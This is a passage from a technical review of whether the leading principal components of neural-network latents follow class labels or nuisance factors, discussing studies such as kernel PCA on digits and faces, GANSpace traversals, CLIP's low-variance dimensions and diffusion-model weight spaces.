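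## Experiments with labelled factors: does the first component follow class or nuisance?

### The same method on different collections

Winant, Schreurs and Suykens (2021), in *Latent Space Exploration Using Generative Kernel PCA*, used one method to make traversals from several labelled collections. They applied kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel directly to the pixels, so their results describe the images as the kernel compares them. The effect of changing the collection is easy to see because there is no neural network to retrain.

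Winant and colleagues decode with a kernel smoother, which returns a weighted average of the S training images whose kernel values are most similar to the edited point (S = 15 for digits and 45 for faces). Every decoded picture is a blend of real images, however far the point has moved, so it is hard to tell from the pictures when a step has left the region of the data.

The first collection contained 1,000 handwritten zeros and 1,000 ones from MNIST. The kernel width was σ² = 50, and there were ten components. Along PC1, a zero gradually turned into a one. PC2 followed the orientation of the digit, and PC3 squeezed the zeros together. The zeros varied less than the ones along PC2, presumably because rotating a round digit changes few pixels. They varied more than the ones along PC3.

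Winant and colleagues also fitted 1,000 zeros alone. PC1 then ran from thin, round zeros to thicker, narrower zeros, and PC2 followed rotation. Removing the ones therefore changed the order of the remaining properties. Orientation had ranked above the squeezing of the zeros in the mixed collection, but it ranked below their shape among zeros alone, probably because the ones had supplied much of the variance in orientation. This comparison is approximate because Winant and colleagues named the properties by looking at a few decoded digits.

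The new PC1 also combined stroke thickness and digit width, because most zeros were either thin and wide or thick and narrow. Few zeros lay in the middle of this axis, and many of those had unusually large reconstruction errors. A traversal from one end to the other would pass through these rare shapes near the mean, much as with the "worm" shapes of Cootes and colleagues.

The face experiment used 1,720 images from the Extended Yale Face Database B, which records the position of the light for each photograph. PC1 followed the overall brightness of the face. PC2 followed whether the light came from the left or the right, a reading consistent with the recorded angles. Neither component followed identity, although the images showed many different people.

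The photographers did not vary brightness and light position separately, although Winant and colleagues describe the two as disentangled. Apart from taking some images without a light source, they changed only the position of the light, and a light further to the side leaves more of the face in shadow. When Winant and colleagues plotted one person's images with the light at constant height, the points followed a roughly circular path across PC1 and PC2. The two components are therefore probably different functions of the same angle, like the sine and cosine pairs that PCA finds for a rotating object.

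Winant and colleagues then kept 130 images of only two people. PC4 turned one person into the other, smoothly in two of three examples. Identity should have appeared in an earlier component, because with two classes all the between-class variance falls along one direction. Their explanation is that the method captures global features such as lighting more readily than local ones such as eyes, and that it needs well-aligned faces. The smoother also averaged 45 of the 130 images at each step, about a third, so even the smooth examples are weak evidence about PC4.

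Earlier face-recognition research found a similar order with ordinary PCA. *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* (Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman, 1997) compared recognition from leading principal components with recognition from directions chosen using identity labels, called Fisherfaces. The leading components of raw pixels largely followed lighting, and dropping the first three reduced errors. Fisherfaces reduced them further. Dropping components may also discard some information about identity.

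Both results depend on comparing images pixel by pixel, which gives lighting more weight than small local details. A trained encoder can weight the two differently, so the order of the principal components of pixels does not predict their order in a network's latents.

### A first component that separates classes

In *Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction*, Konar, Ngairangbam and colleagues (2025) measured how well each principal component separates two classes of simulated jets, the sprays of particles that emerge from collisions in a particle accelerator. They trained four types of neural network to tell whether a quark or a gluon had started each jet, using two million jets split equally between the classes. Each network represented a jet by 384 numbers before classifying it, and the researchers ran PCA on these latents without decoding them.

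They scored each component by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen jet of one class has a higher coordinate than a randomly chosen jet of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. PC1 scored between 0.873 and 0.888 in the four types of network, compared with about 0.90 for the networks' own outputs. PC3 scored between 0.50 and 0.53, and PC2 scored at most 0.55 except in one network, where it reached 0.61. These scores used coordinates averaged over ten training runs, so a single run may do slightly worse.

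Class unsurprisingly comes first here, since the networks learned from exactly these labels and there were only two classes. However, class need not account for most of the variance along PC1. If the coordinates in each class follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 puts the two means 1.66 within-class standard deviations apart. With classes of equal size, the between-class variance is then 1.66²/4 = 0.69 times the within-class variance. On these assumptions, the label accounts for only about 40% of the variance along PC1.

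Konar and colleagues also tried to predict the components from about 1,000 established measures of how energy is spread within a jet. A linear combination of these measures accounted for 92% to 97% of the variance of PC1. The measures with the largest weights describe angular patterns across many particles. PC1 seems to be a continuous property of jets that tends to differ between quarks and gluons, although 1,000 measures have an advantage over a single label in predicting it. Moving along PC1 would change this property even among jets of the same class.

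### Leading components that follow time, background or colour

A network can also learn class labels without encoding them in its first components. Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, trained a network with five layers of 700 units each on MNIST digits. The network received only the image for the first ten time steps, then both the image and a digit label for the remaining 15. Training reduced the network's activity when the label was correct and increased it when the label was wrong. To classify an image, the researchers tried all ten labels and chose the one that produced the least activity, which was correct for 95% of test images.

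Smith and colleagues ran PCA on each layer's activity and trained small networks to read the digit from three neighbouring components at a time. Digits were easier to read from components 4 to 6 than from the first three, and components 4 to 10 held the most information. Beyond component 20, accuracy fell to chance. When the label was correct, the latents of every digit followed a similar loop through the first three components, starting and ending at low activity.

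The first three components therefore mostly captured the time course that all images shared. This happened because many time steps were analysed together, not because of class or a nuisance factor in the picture. Subtracting the average latent at each time step before the fit would remove the shared course. Researchers face a similar choice when they pool vectors from every position in an image encoder's grid, because position itself may then account for much of the variance. The experiment is also a limited test of what the network extracts from images, since the network receives the label as an input after the tenth step.

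Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) found in *JEPA-Bisim* that the first component (PC1) followed the background. They used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a ball has to reach a target in a maze, and took images of three maze states against three backgrounds. In the latents of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, images of the same state lay far apart along PC1 when their backgrounds differed. PC1 also mostly reflected background and layout when mapped across the 196 patches of a single maze image, both in DINOv2 and in two similar encoders, SimDINOv2 and iBOT.

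Toso and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and it is based on plots, without a measure of correlation. The design also strongly favours the background. Changing the background affects most of the patches, while moving a small ball affects only a few, so a latent that joins all the patches will usually change more with the background. A collection with one background and many ball positions could easily have a different PC1.

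They did show that background matters to a system built on these latents. DINO-WM, which uses DINOv2's latents to plan the ball's movements, succeeded in 80% of trials with the original background. Its success rate fell by a relative average of 21.5% across five changes to the scene, and by 40% with a strong colour gradient. Toso and colleagues trained an additional encoder to place states close together if they lead to similar future states. Part of its training required the latents to keep some variance along every principal component except the first. With this encoder, the success rate was 78% and did not fall on average when the scene changed. Each rate comes from only 50 trials. The new encoder also differed in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of PC1.

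Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained ResNet-18 to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They took the training images' latents from an early layer, averaged them over positions in the image, and ran PCA. They then projected the latents of photographs with ink marks onto each component and measured how well it separated ink similar in colour to the lesions, such as red, from ink of other colours, such as green or black.

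Components with more variance tended to separate the colours better, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between variance and separation score (1 would mean that the two orders agree completely). The variance came from images without ink, so the ink shifted the latents along directions that already varied a lot in ordinary photographs. However, this was an early layer, where a strong response to colour is expected, and the order could be different closer to the classifier's output. A correlation of 0.47 is also too weak to predict what PC1 follows.

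Anthony and colleagues investigated why methods for detecting unfamiliar images often missed ink that looked unlike a lesion. Some of these methods divide a shift along each component by the usual spread along it, so a large colour change along a high-variance component counts for little. When they removed the five components that best separated the colours, the gap in detection between similar and dissimilar ink narrowed for several methods. They chose these components using colour charts and tested their removal on ink, so the directions were not specific to one type of object.

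### The components with the least variance

Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, examined the components with the least variance in CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. They computed one covariance matrix from about 1.45 million images and another from one million captions, scaled each to a total variance of 1, and averaged them. In the 768-dimensional ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, the variance dropped sharply over the last 164 components. Each of these had a variance below about 0.00025, so together they hold at most about 4% of the total.

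They tested these components by removing them and using CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs. The correct category was among its top five predictions for 91.1% of the photographs, compared with 91.2% before the removal. Removing 164 random directions reduced this to 89.3%, but those directions would contain about 21% of the variance on average, around five times as much as the removed components. The comparison therefore supports discarding the lowest-variance components, but it doesn't show that they hold less information per unit of variance than random directions do.

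The directions in which CLIP's latents hardly vary are much the same within a single ImageNet category as across the whole collection. For each category, Grzywaczewski and colleagues took the 164 components with the least variance and compared the subspace they span with the one shared across the whole collection. On a score that is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, the average exceeded 0.9, while two random subspaces of this size would score about 0.21. The comparison doesn't cover the leading components, where either class or nuisance factors could account for most of the variance.

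Low variance can also mean that a feature is rare in the collection. The images with the largest coordinates in this subspace were mostly placeholders that websites show when a picture is unavailable. When Grzywaczewski and colleagues estimated the image covariance from ImageNet alone, the images that stood out were instead about Marvel films. They suggest that this is because ImageNet is older than the films. A low-variance component may therefore represent something specific that the images used for the fit lacked.

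### What a correlation with a label leaves open

Suppose a share p of the images belongs to one class and the rest to another, and δ is the difference between the class means. The correlation between the label and the coordinate along component vₖ is then

r = √(p(1 − p)) · (vₖ·δ) / √λₖ.

Whether the first component follows class depends on how far apart the classes lie along it, compared with the total spread along it. This comparison doesn't show what else changes along the component.

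In the earlier example with brighter light for the dogs, where δ = (4, 2), PC1 was (0.71, 0.71), with variance 7. Its correlation with species is 0.5 × 4.24/√7 = 0.80, and its correlation with brightness is 0.84. A researcher who had only species labels would call PC1 a class axis, while one who had only light readings would call it a lighting axis.

A researcher with labels for both species and brightness can hold one fixed and examine the other. Within a single species, PC1 still has a correlation of 0.89 with brightness, so differences between species don't fully explain the correlation. Among photographs of equal brightness, the two species differ by 2.83 along PC1, four times the remaining standard deviation of 0.71. PC1 therefore follows both factors, which its overall correlation with either one could not show.

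Sometimes the way the data were collected makes this check impossible. Winant and colleagues also applied kernel PCA to 785 heartbeat recordings, and the components separated normal beats from those driven by a pacemaker. The normal beats came from four patients and the paced beats from four others, so any lasting difference between the two groups of patients, such as heartbeat shape or electrode placement, would also separate the classes. The labels cannot rule out this explanation because no patient contributed both kinds of beat.

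Searching many components for the one that best matches a label can also produce a match by chance. With 50 images in each class and no real difference between the classes, a component's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If a researcher tests 64 independent components and counts separation in either direction, the best one will typically score about 0.65. Scoring the chosen component on new images avoids this problem. Testing it on a different type of object, as Anthony and colleagues did with charts and ink, is a stricter check.

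Finally, a label may be easy to predict from a component that the network never uses. Removing the component and measuring the network's performance, as in the CLIP experiment, tests more directly whether the network uses it, but only for the task tested. Naming ImageNet objects, for example, might not require information about lighting that another task would need.

### Using labels to separate class from nuisance

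Labels can also help to choose the directions. The methods below differ mainly in which labels they need and which variation they analyse.

| Method | Labels needed | Variation analysed |
|---|---|---|
| PCA within classes | The class of each image | Spread of latents around their own class mean |
| PCA on matched pairs | Which images form a pair that differs in one factor | Differences between the two latents in each pair |
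| Linear discriminant analysis | The class of each image | Spread of class means relative to the spread within classes |
| Demixed PCA | The value of every factor studied, with all combinations present | Average effect of each factor |
| PCA on group means | Which images share the same nuisance conditions | Spread of the group means |

**PCA within classes.** This is PCA on W alone, which picked out brightness in the cat and dog example. It removes only the differences between labelled classes, so if the label is simply "dog", differences between breeds remain and the first component might follow breed. Pooling the classes also hides differences in how each one varies. In the MNIST experiment, orientation mattered more for ones than for zeros, so a single set of components would describe neither digit exactly. Fitting each class separately avoids this but leaves fewer images for each fit.

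**PCA on matched pairs.** If two images show the same object under different lighting, the difference between their latents contains only the effect of the lighting. PCA on many such differences finds the directions in which lighting moves the latents. This improves on PCA within classes only if the pairs match closely. For two images drawn independently from the same class, the covariance of the difference is exactly twice the within-class covariance, so random pairs give the same components.

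The method can also isolate class, by pairing each dog with a cat photographed in equal light. In the example above, subtracting the cat's latent from the dog's in every pair gives an average difference of (4, 0), which lies along the species axis and has no brightness component. This mean difference is the direction of interest. PCA usually starts by subtracting the mean, which here would remove the average effect of species and leave only how that effect varies from pair to pair.

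Researchers can create pairs by editing images. Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts in their skin photographs while keeping the texture. They turned reddish charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. They used the edited images to check that colour itself caused the detection gap, but the same pairs would also work for PCA. Editing can leave traces, which also enter the differences within each pair. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the heart in chest X-rays, they smoothed the edge of the edited region.

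**Linear discriminant analysis** gave W⁻¹δ for the cats and dogs. With any number of classes, it finds the directions v that maximise vᵀBv / vᵀWv. W must be invertible, which is impossible when the latents have more dimensions than the images can span. Belhumeur and colleagues had far fewer face photographs than pixels in each one, so they first used PCA to reduce the number of dimensions.

A discriminant direction is useful for telling classes apart but can be a poor direction for a traversal. Suppose two class means differ by δ = (1, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If W is the within-class covariance, the discriminant direction W⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second coordinate doesn't depend on class, but it gets a large weight because subtracting it cancels noise that the two coordinates share. Moving a latent along this direction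 would change the second coordinate almost as much as the first, so the decoded images would show a change unrelated to class. For a traversal, δ is the better direction in this example because it is the difference between the average latents of the two classes.

Neuroscientists use **demixed PCA**, described in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, when they know several factors for each recording. The method first averages the data for every combination of factors, then splits these averages into the effect of each factor and their interactions. Suppose the mean latents are (0, 0) for cats in dim light, (0, 4) for cats in bright light, (4, 0) for dogs in dim light and (4, 6) for dogs in bright light. The overall mean is (2, 2.5). Relative to this mean, averaging over light puts cats at (−2, −0.5) and dogs at (2, 0.5), and averaging over species puts dim light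 at (0, −2.5) and bright light at (0, 2.5). The remainder is the interaction, which is (0, 0.5) for cats in dim light and dogs in bright light, and (0, −0.5) for the other two combinations. It is nonzero because bright light moves the dogs' latents further than the cats'.

For each effect, the method then finds two sets of directions. Projecting the full data onto the first set measures the effect, and the second set is used to rebuild the effect from those measurements. This solves the problem with discriminant directions, because the first set can cancel shared noise while the second shows how the latents move. A traversal should therefore use the second set. The averages can weight every combination of factors equally, so the result need not depend on how many images of each kind the researcher collected.

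The main drawback is that every combination must be present. The three maze states and three backgrounds in the experiment by Toso and colleagues form such a design, although at most two directions can separate three states. Internet photographs rarely have complete labels, and some combinations may hardly exist.

**PCA on group means.** *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Recognition via Variational Autoencoder-Based Data Augmentation* (Hsu, Zhang and Glass, 2017) found nuisance directions without class or nuisance labels. A variational autoencoder was trained to represent each roughly syllable-long piece of speech as a latent vector of 64 numbers. The speaker, microphone and background noise usually stay the same throughout an utterance, while the speech sounds keep changing. Averaging an utterance's latent vectors therefore removes most of the effect of the sounds and keeps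 the effect of the speaker and recording conditions. PCA on these averages gave the nuisance directions, and the first few accounted for most of the variance.

This only requires knowing which pieces belong to the same utterance. Averaging doesn't completely remove the speech sounds, though. The mean of N independent pieces keeps 1/N of the variance within utterances, so more of the speech sounds remain when utterances are short. Hsu and colleagues also assumed that the autoencoder represents speech sounds and nuisance factors in perpendicular subspaces, which an earlier study had supported.

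They used the directions to create new training data for a speech recognizer. For each utterance, they drew a random step along every component, scaled by that component's standard deviation, and added the sum of the steps to every piece of the utterance. They then decoded the result and kept the original transcript. Another version replaced one utterance's mean latent with another's. Training on data from such methods lowered the recognizer's word error rate on noisy speech by as much as 35 percentage points. This suggests that the changes left most of the words intact, but it doesn't show that each component altered only a nuisance factor.

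The same approach could work for images taken in sessions with constant lighting and the same camera, provided each session included a similar mix of classes. If one session contained only dogs and another only cats, the session means would differ by species as well as lighting, and PCA would again combine the two.

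## Traversals of image generators in their own latent space

Many visual properties have no labels, so researchers often rely on looking at traversals. This is easy with an image generator because its own layers turn an edited latent into a picture. The pictures still need interpretation, because a change from one to the next may come from what the generator learned, from things that tend to occur together in its training photographs, or from the way PCA combines directions.

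*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of traversal popular. It used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random numbers into pictures that a second network can't distinguish from photographs. The method needs no labels or new training. PCA on a million random samples took about two minutes for the generator StyleGAN and an hour and a half for BigGAN.

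### PCA on StyleGAN and BigGAN

StyleGAN starts from a random vector z. A small eight-layer network converts z into a second vector, w, which is an input to every layer of the main network. PCA on z would be pointless, because z has the same variance in every direction. The small network stretches some directions more than others, so the w vectors have meaningful principal components. Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on w, added a multiple of one component to the w of an image, and used the main network to generate an image from the result.

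BigGAN has no w. Its first layer receives z and a class vector that specifies the category, such as husky, and later layers receive z again. Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on the first layer's output, y, then found the direction uₖ in z that corresponds to each component k by minimising Σ‖uₖ·xⱼ − zⱼ‖² over a new set of samples, where xⱼ is the coordinate of sample j along component k. The solution is uₖ = Σ xⱼ·zⱼ / Σ xⱼ², and the edited input is z + a·uₖ, where a sets the size of the edit.

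This regression works well because the first layer is linear, with y = P·z + Q·c + b, where c is the class vector. If each coordinate of z has variance 1, the covariance of y for a fixed class is PPᵀ, so each component satisfies PPᵀvₖ = λₖvₖ. With enough samples, the regression gives uₖ = Pᵀvₖ/λₖ. Then P·uₖ = vₖ, so moving z by a·uₖ moves y by exactly a·vₖ. The edited y therefore always has an input that produces it, which avoids the pre-image problem at this layer. However, the later layers also receive the edited z, so the change in the picture doesn't come from the first layer alone.

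### What the components changed

In every generator that Härkönen and colleagues examined, only about the first 20 components made large changes to viewpoint and layout. Later components changed the object's appearance, the background and small details. For StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the first 100 of the 512 components accounted for 85% of the variance. Faces redrawn from those 100 alone kept nearly all their overall appearance, and the other 412 made small but visible adjustments to shape and tone.

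They also tested the first eight components together on a generator of cat pictures. When they fixed those eight coordinates and randomized the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat's appearance and the background changed. When they randomized the first eight and fixed the rest, the pose and camera angle changed while the colours and appearance stayed much the same. They repeated both tests with eight random directions in the space of w. Almost everything changed when they fixed these eight and randomized the rest, and almost nothing changed when they randomized only these eight.

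Eight random directions hold on average 8/512, or 1.6%, of the variance, so randomizing them would have little effect whatever they represent. This makes the results for random directions less informative than they look. The split between pose and appearance is more interesting because variance alone doesn't explain it.

The first eight components hold more variance than any other eight perpendicular directions, so a fair comparison requires enlarging the random moves until they change the picture by a similar amount. Härkönen and colleagues enlarged the moves along 20 random directions for several generators and found that each direction mixed pose with appearance. But those directions were in z, and the small network that maps z to w bends straight lines.

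The split was less clean for faces. PC1 mostly changed apparent gender, and PC2 combined head rotation with gender. (Härkönen and colleagues number components from zero, so they call these 0 and 1.) No component moved the face across the frame, because the FFHQ photographs are carefully aligned, as Sirovich and Kirby's were. But in BigGAN, PC1 moved the object across the frame and PC7 zoomed in or out.

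### Why BigGAN's first component could not follow class

BigGAN can draw many kinds of object, but Härkönen and colleagues held the class vector fixed in every experiment, so their results can't show whether PC1 follows class. The term Q·c is the same for all samples, and subtracting the mean removes it. The remaining covariance, PPᵀ, is the within-class covariance, so no component could separate one class from another.

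PPᵀ doesn't depend on c either, so every class must have the same components at this layer. This explains why Härkönen and colleagues observed identical components across classes in the cases they tested. The argument would not apply to a later, nonlinear layer, or to an encoder whose latents vary in different ways for different classes.

Drawing a random class for each sample would have made the covariance PPᵀ + Q·Cov(c)·Qᵀ, where the second term is the between-class covariance. If that term were large enough, PC1 would follow class instead of position in the frame. *GANSpace* contains no such experiment, so its BigGAN results don't show whether class or position would come first.

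This can't be settled from the StyleGAN models either, because each was trained on one type of picture, such as faces, cars, cats or churches. In the face model, PC1 followed apparent gender, which is the closest thing that model has to a class. So viewpoint was not always the first component, even without labels or a mixture of object categories.

The w vectors also probably have a simpler distribution than a mixed collection of encoder latents. Härkönen and colleagues projected a million of them onto the components and found a single peak along each one, with no separate clusters for properties such as wearing glasses. Pairs of coordinates shared at most 0.3 bits of information, while each coordinate alone contained 6.9 to 8.7 bits. This is evidence against one factor producing several wave-shaped components here, because two coordinates of a point on a circle would share much more information.

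Encoder latents from several classes again include between-class variance, and they may form clusters with off-manifold gaps between them. A recognition encoder may also lack a direction for viewpoint, so a viewpoint component in BigGAN or StyleGAN is no reason to expect one in these latents.

The same component can mean different things in different classes. In BigGAN, the zoom component had the same effect in every class tested, but some later components did not. A component that made the picture bluer suggested winter in some classes and only night in others. A researcher who examined only one class could easily give the component too specific a name.

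### Limiting an edit to some layers

Each layer of StyleGAN receives its own copy of w, so a researcher can edit the copies that go to some layers and leave the others alone. Härkönen and colleagues used this to make edits more specific. Applying PC2 of the face model to only the first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender and identity than applying it to every layer. PC5 changed lighting, age and hairstyle together, but applying it only from the sixth layer onwards changed mainly the lighting. PC11, applied to only two layers, changed hair colour.

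They found that BigGAN allows similar edits if the copies of z sent to different layers can vary separately. They judged its layer inputs "more entangled" than StyleGAN's, but still found edits that change clouds, foliage and the time of day.

These edits are useful for making pictures, but the clean head rotation comes from applying PC2 at just three layers, so it doesn't show that PC2 itself represents head rotation. A researcher analysing a single latent from an encoder usually has no equivalent choice of layers, so the relevant comparison is the component applied at every layer.

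### Photographs, generator or PCA?

The layer-limited edits show that some of the mixing in a component is avoidable. With them, the generator can turn a head with less change to the person's gender, so it can at least partly separate the two. PCA combined them in one direction, and applying that direction to every layer made both changes visible. PCA's requirement that components be at right angles to each other can contribute to such mixing even when the generator has a separate direction for each factor.

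Other changes still occurred together after Härkönen and colleagues limited each edit to certain layers. Making a car sportier also put it on a more open road, while family cars appeared in woods or on city streets. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. At one extreme of the gender edit, male-looking subjects tended to have a microphone in front of them. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that marketing photographs explain the car backgrounds and that dog portraits may explain the mouths.

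These explanations are plausible but were not checked against the training photographs. A researcher could count how often sporty cars appear on open roads in the photographs and in random pictures from the generator. Similar proportions would suggest that the generator has reproduced the correlation. A much higher proportion in the generated pictures would suggest that training has exaggerated it. If neither set shows a strong correlation but the traversal does, the chosen direction is the likely cause.

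Some edits worked only from certain starting images. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and edits for makeup and lipstick had little or no effect on male faces. Combining edits for masculinity and age gave every combination except a masculine child. Härkönen and colleagues call these "disallowed combinations". The edits may have failed because such combinations were rare in the photographs, but a failed edit shows only that one direction didn't work from one starting image, and another direction might still produce the missing picture.

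The choice of direction also seems to matter. Härkönen and colleagues compared their PCA edits with edits along directions that other researchers had found using labels or classifiers. Some of the PCA edits looked nearly the same as the supervised ones. Overall, they saw slightly more unwanted change in the PCA edits, such as the loss of a microphone or hair, although in one case they saw less. If a supervised direction avoids an unwanted change in the same generator, the correlation in the photographs cannot fully explain that change.

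### What the reviewers questioned

NeurIPS (2020) accepted *GANSpace* and published four reviews of it. Reviewer 1 recommended rejection, mainly because the experiments didn't show whether PCA or the layer-limited editing made the results interpretable. The reviewer asked to see the same edits along the original coordinate axes of w, which need no PCA. After the authors' reply, two of the other three reviewers raised the same concern but still favoured acceptance.

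The objection matters because layer-limited editing gives a researcher so many candidates. The face generator has 18 layers, which form 171 unbroken ranges, so 512 components give 87,552 possible edits before choosing how far to move. A search through that many edits along random directions might also turn up some attractive ones. Reviewer 4 asked how many directions the authors had considered before choosing, for example, one that resembled "glasses". *GANSpace* doesn't give this count, and its matches to supervised edits were found by hand.

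Selection is less of a problem for the claims about the first 20 components, because Härkönen and colleagues show all 20 for four generators, including the mixed and unclear ones. But almost all the evidence is visual, and the reviewers criticized the lack of measurements. The attractive edits show that some directions have a recognizable effect. They don't show how common such directions are or whether PCA finds them more often than another method.

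Reviewer 4 also saw the mixed edits as a strength. The reviewer argued that changing the road along with the car isn't a flaw if the photographs contain no sporty cars against the original background, and that such edits could reveal relationships in an unfamiliar dataset. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, which the researcher can then test on the dataset itself.

Principal components can also be useful as a group even if none of them has a clear meaning. In *A Good Image Generator Is What You Need for High-Resolution Video Synthesis* (2021), Tian, Ren and colleagues made videos by moving from one latent to the next in a fixed image generator. A second network learned how far to move along each component between frames. On a collection of sports videos, removing this scheme lowered a standard quality score from 33.95 to 28.20. The comparison removed both the PCA directions and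 the prediction of changes from the previous frame, so it doesn't show how much PCA contributed.

### Components of diffusion activations

Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove some of it in each of many steps, guided by a text prompt. The network that removes the noise, a U-Net, computes new activations at every layer in every step. There is no single vector like a GAN's w, so a researcher has to decide which activations to analyse.

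In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) compared their method, Conceptor, with PCA on U-Net activations. Conceptor describes a concept such as "a nurse" or "affection" as a weighted combination of words. For the PCA comparison, they generated 100 images of each concept, recorded the activations at different steps and kept 50 components. They then generated new images, replacing the activations with their projections onto those components.

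A test on 188 concepts compared images from PCA and Conceptor with the images that Stable Diffusion normally produces. On a CLIP-based measure of image similarity, PCA scored 83.0 on average and Conceptor 86.2. On a measure of distance between whole collections of images, where lower is better, PCA scored 19.8 and Conceptor 9.8, while two sets of ordinary Stable Diffusion images scored 7.1. These scores measure how well 50 components preserve the images, not whether any one component has a clear meaning. Even meaningless directions can preserve an image if there are enough of them.

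Chefer and colleagues tested what the components mean by removing each of the top five in turn for four concepts and looking at the regenerated images. They concluded that most components were not easily interpretable, because removing one did not cause a coherent change across the images. They made this judgement themselves, from only 20 components.

Removing a component is also a different test from moving along it. Removal sets every image to the same coordinate on that component, usually the average. If the component represented brightness, dark images would become brighter and bright ones darker, while images near the average would hardly change. A viewer could think the effect was incoherent even though the component had a simple meaning. Moving every image in the same direction along the component would avoid this problem.

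Each PCA also covered images of only one concept, so no component could follow class, as in BigGAN. If a researcher pools activations from different denoising steps, the leading components may mostly follow the progress of denoising, as the first components in the experiment by Smith and colleagues followed time. The result therefore suggests that PCA on diffusion activations may be hard to interpret, but it's weak evidence that the activations lack interpretable directions.

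### Components of model weights

*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) created about 65,000 customized versions of a diffusion model based on Stable Diffusion, each adjusted to draw one particular person. It represented each version as a vector of the roughly 100,000 numbers that specify its adjustments, and ran PCA on these vectors. A "latent" here stands for a whole model, and decoding it means running that model with a prompt. Editing the latent changes the person in every picture the model then draws.

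The first three components each mixed several properties. PC1 appeared to change age, hair colour and hairstyle, PC2 gender and skin complexion, and PC3 age, skin complexion and facial hair. None of them appeared to change head pose, probably because each model had to learn what a person looks like, and pose varies between pictures of the same person.

Because of this mixing, the researchers used PCA only to reduce the number of dimensions, not to edit images along single components. For editing, they trained linear classifiers on labels such as "male" and moved at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. The number of components mattered for fine details. With only the first 100, a direction for "goatee" relied on skin colour and other misleading cues. With 1,000, it changed the beard and little else, and with 10,000 it could also change the eyes or clothes. A recognizable property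 may therefore need a combination of hundreds of components.

PCA on weights also has a problem of scale. Each adjustment to a layer is the product of a column b and a row aᵀ, and PCA treats the entries of b and a as separate coordinates. Doubling b and halving a therefore gives the same model but a different vector for PCA. Starting all the models from the same values would make large differences of this kind less likely, but the variances would still depend on how training divides the adjustment between b and a.

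The edit is also not quite a straight move in the weights that the model uses. If a step of size s changes b by s·p and a by s·q, the product becomes

(b + s·p)(a + s·q)ᵀ = baᵀ + s(paᵀ + bqᵀ) + s²pqᵀ.

The change in the model is almost proportional to s for small steps, but the last term matters more as the steps get larger, so doubling the step doesn't exactly double the change.

### PCA inside an autoencoder

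Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-VAE*, computed PCA while training the network. Despite its name, their model lacks the random sampling step of an ordinary variational autoencoder. An encoder produces a latent h, a PCA layer projects it onto the leading components, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the projection. During training, the layer updates its mean μ and components C after each batch of images, so they follow the changing latents. Lu and colleagues tested only how well the model reconstructs images, not whether it can generate new ones.

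They trained it on CelebA-HQ, which contains 30,000 celebrity photographs. In a version with one latent vector for the whole image, they varied each of the first five components while holding the others fixed. PC1 changed the overall illumination, PC2 changed the head pose, PC3 shifted the face from masculine to feminine, PC4 changed the shading of the face, and PC5 changed the amount of hair. These descriptions are clearer than those of the leading components in the weight study, but they come from a single held-out face.

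Later components were more mixed. PC8 combined a smile with more feminine features and a sad expression with more masculine ones. PC10 combined sunglasses and a confident pose with masculine features. Lu and colleagues think these combinations arise because the properties occur together in the photographs. As with the sporty cars, this explanation would be stronger if they had counted how often that happens.

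It's also unclear how much the PCA layer contributed to the meaning of individual components. Rotating the retained components among themselves leaves the layer's output, μ + CCᵀ(h − μ), unchanged. The reconstruction error is therefore the same whether an axis represents pose alone or a mixture of pose and gender, as in an ordinary autoencoder.

The individual axes come from the variance of the latents, as in PCA run after training. Pham and colleagues had argued that PCA on an ordinary autoencoder's latents is not useful, so a direct comparison would be interesting. Lu and colleagues compared their model with other autoencoders on reconstruction quality, but not on the meaning of components fitted after training.

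The first component for faces has no fixed meaning. In these studies, it corresponded to apparent gender in StyleGAN2, age and hair in the customized models, and illumination in PCA-VAE. The photographs and the networks both differed, so the comparison can't show which caused the change.

### Who judged the components, and from how many images

All four studies relied on the researchers' own reading of the pictures to decide what a component meant.

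| Latents analysed | How the researchers judged a component | Components and images examined |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN and BigGAN latents | Named the change along a traversal | First 20 components shown for each of four generators, plus selected later ones |
| Stable Diffusion activations | Removed the component and looked for a consistent change | Top five components for each of four concepts |
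| Weights of customized models | Named the changes along a traversal | First three components |
| PCA-VAE latents | Named the change along a traversal | First five components on one face, plus PC8 and PC10 in a supplement |

The million samples in *GANSpace* and the 65,000 models in the weight study helped estimate the components accurately. They didn't add evidence about what the components mean, because the researchers interpreted only a few traversals, and even an accurately estimated component can have an unclear or mixed effect.

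Two of the studies asked other people to judge their results, but not the principal components. Chefer and colleagues asked which verbal description best matched a set of images, and 70% of the 160 responses favoured Conceptor. PCA was not among the choices because it produces no words. In the weight study, 25 people compared face edits. They preferred the classifier-based edits to those from a competing method in 71.6% of comparisons and to those made by editing prompts in 87.2%, which supports the directions found with labels.

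A more direct test would show people traversals from many starting images without telling them how the researcher chose the directions. The traversals would follow every leading component, as well as random directions scaled to change the images by a similar amount. Each person would describe the changes they see, and the researcher would measure how often the descriptions agree. This would show whether principal components are easier to interpret than random directions, and what share of the components have a meaning that people other than the researcher can recognize.

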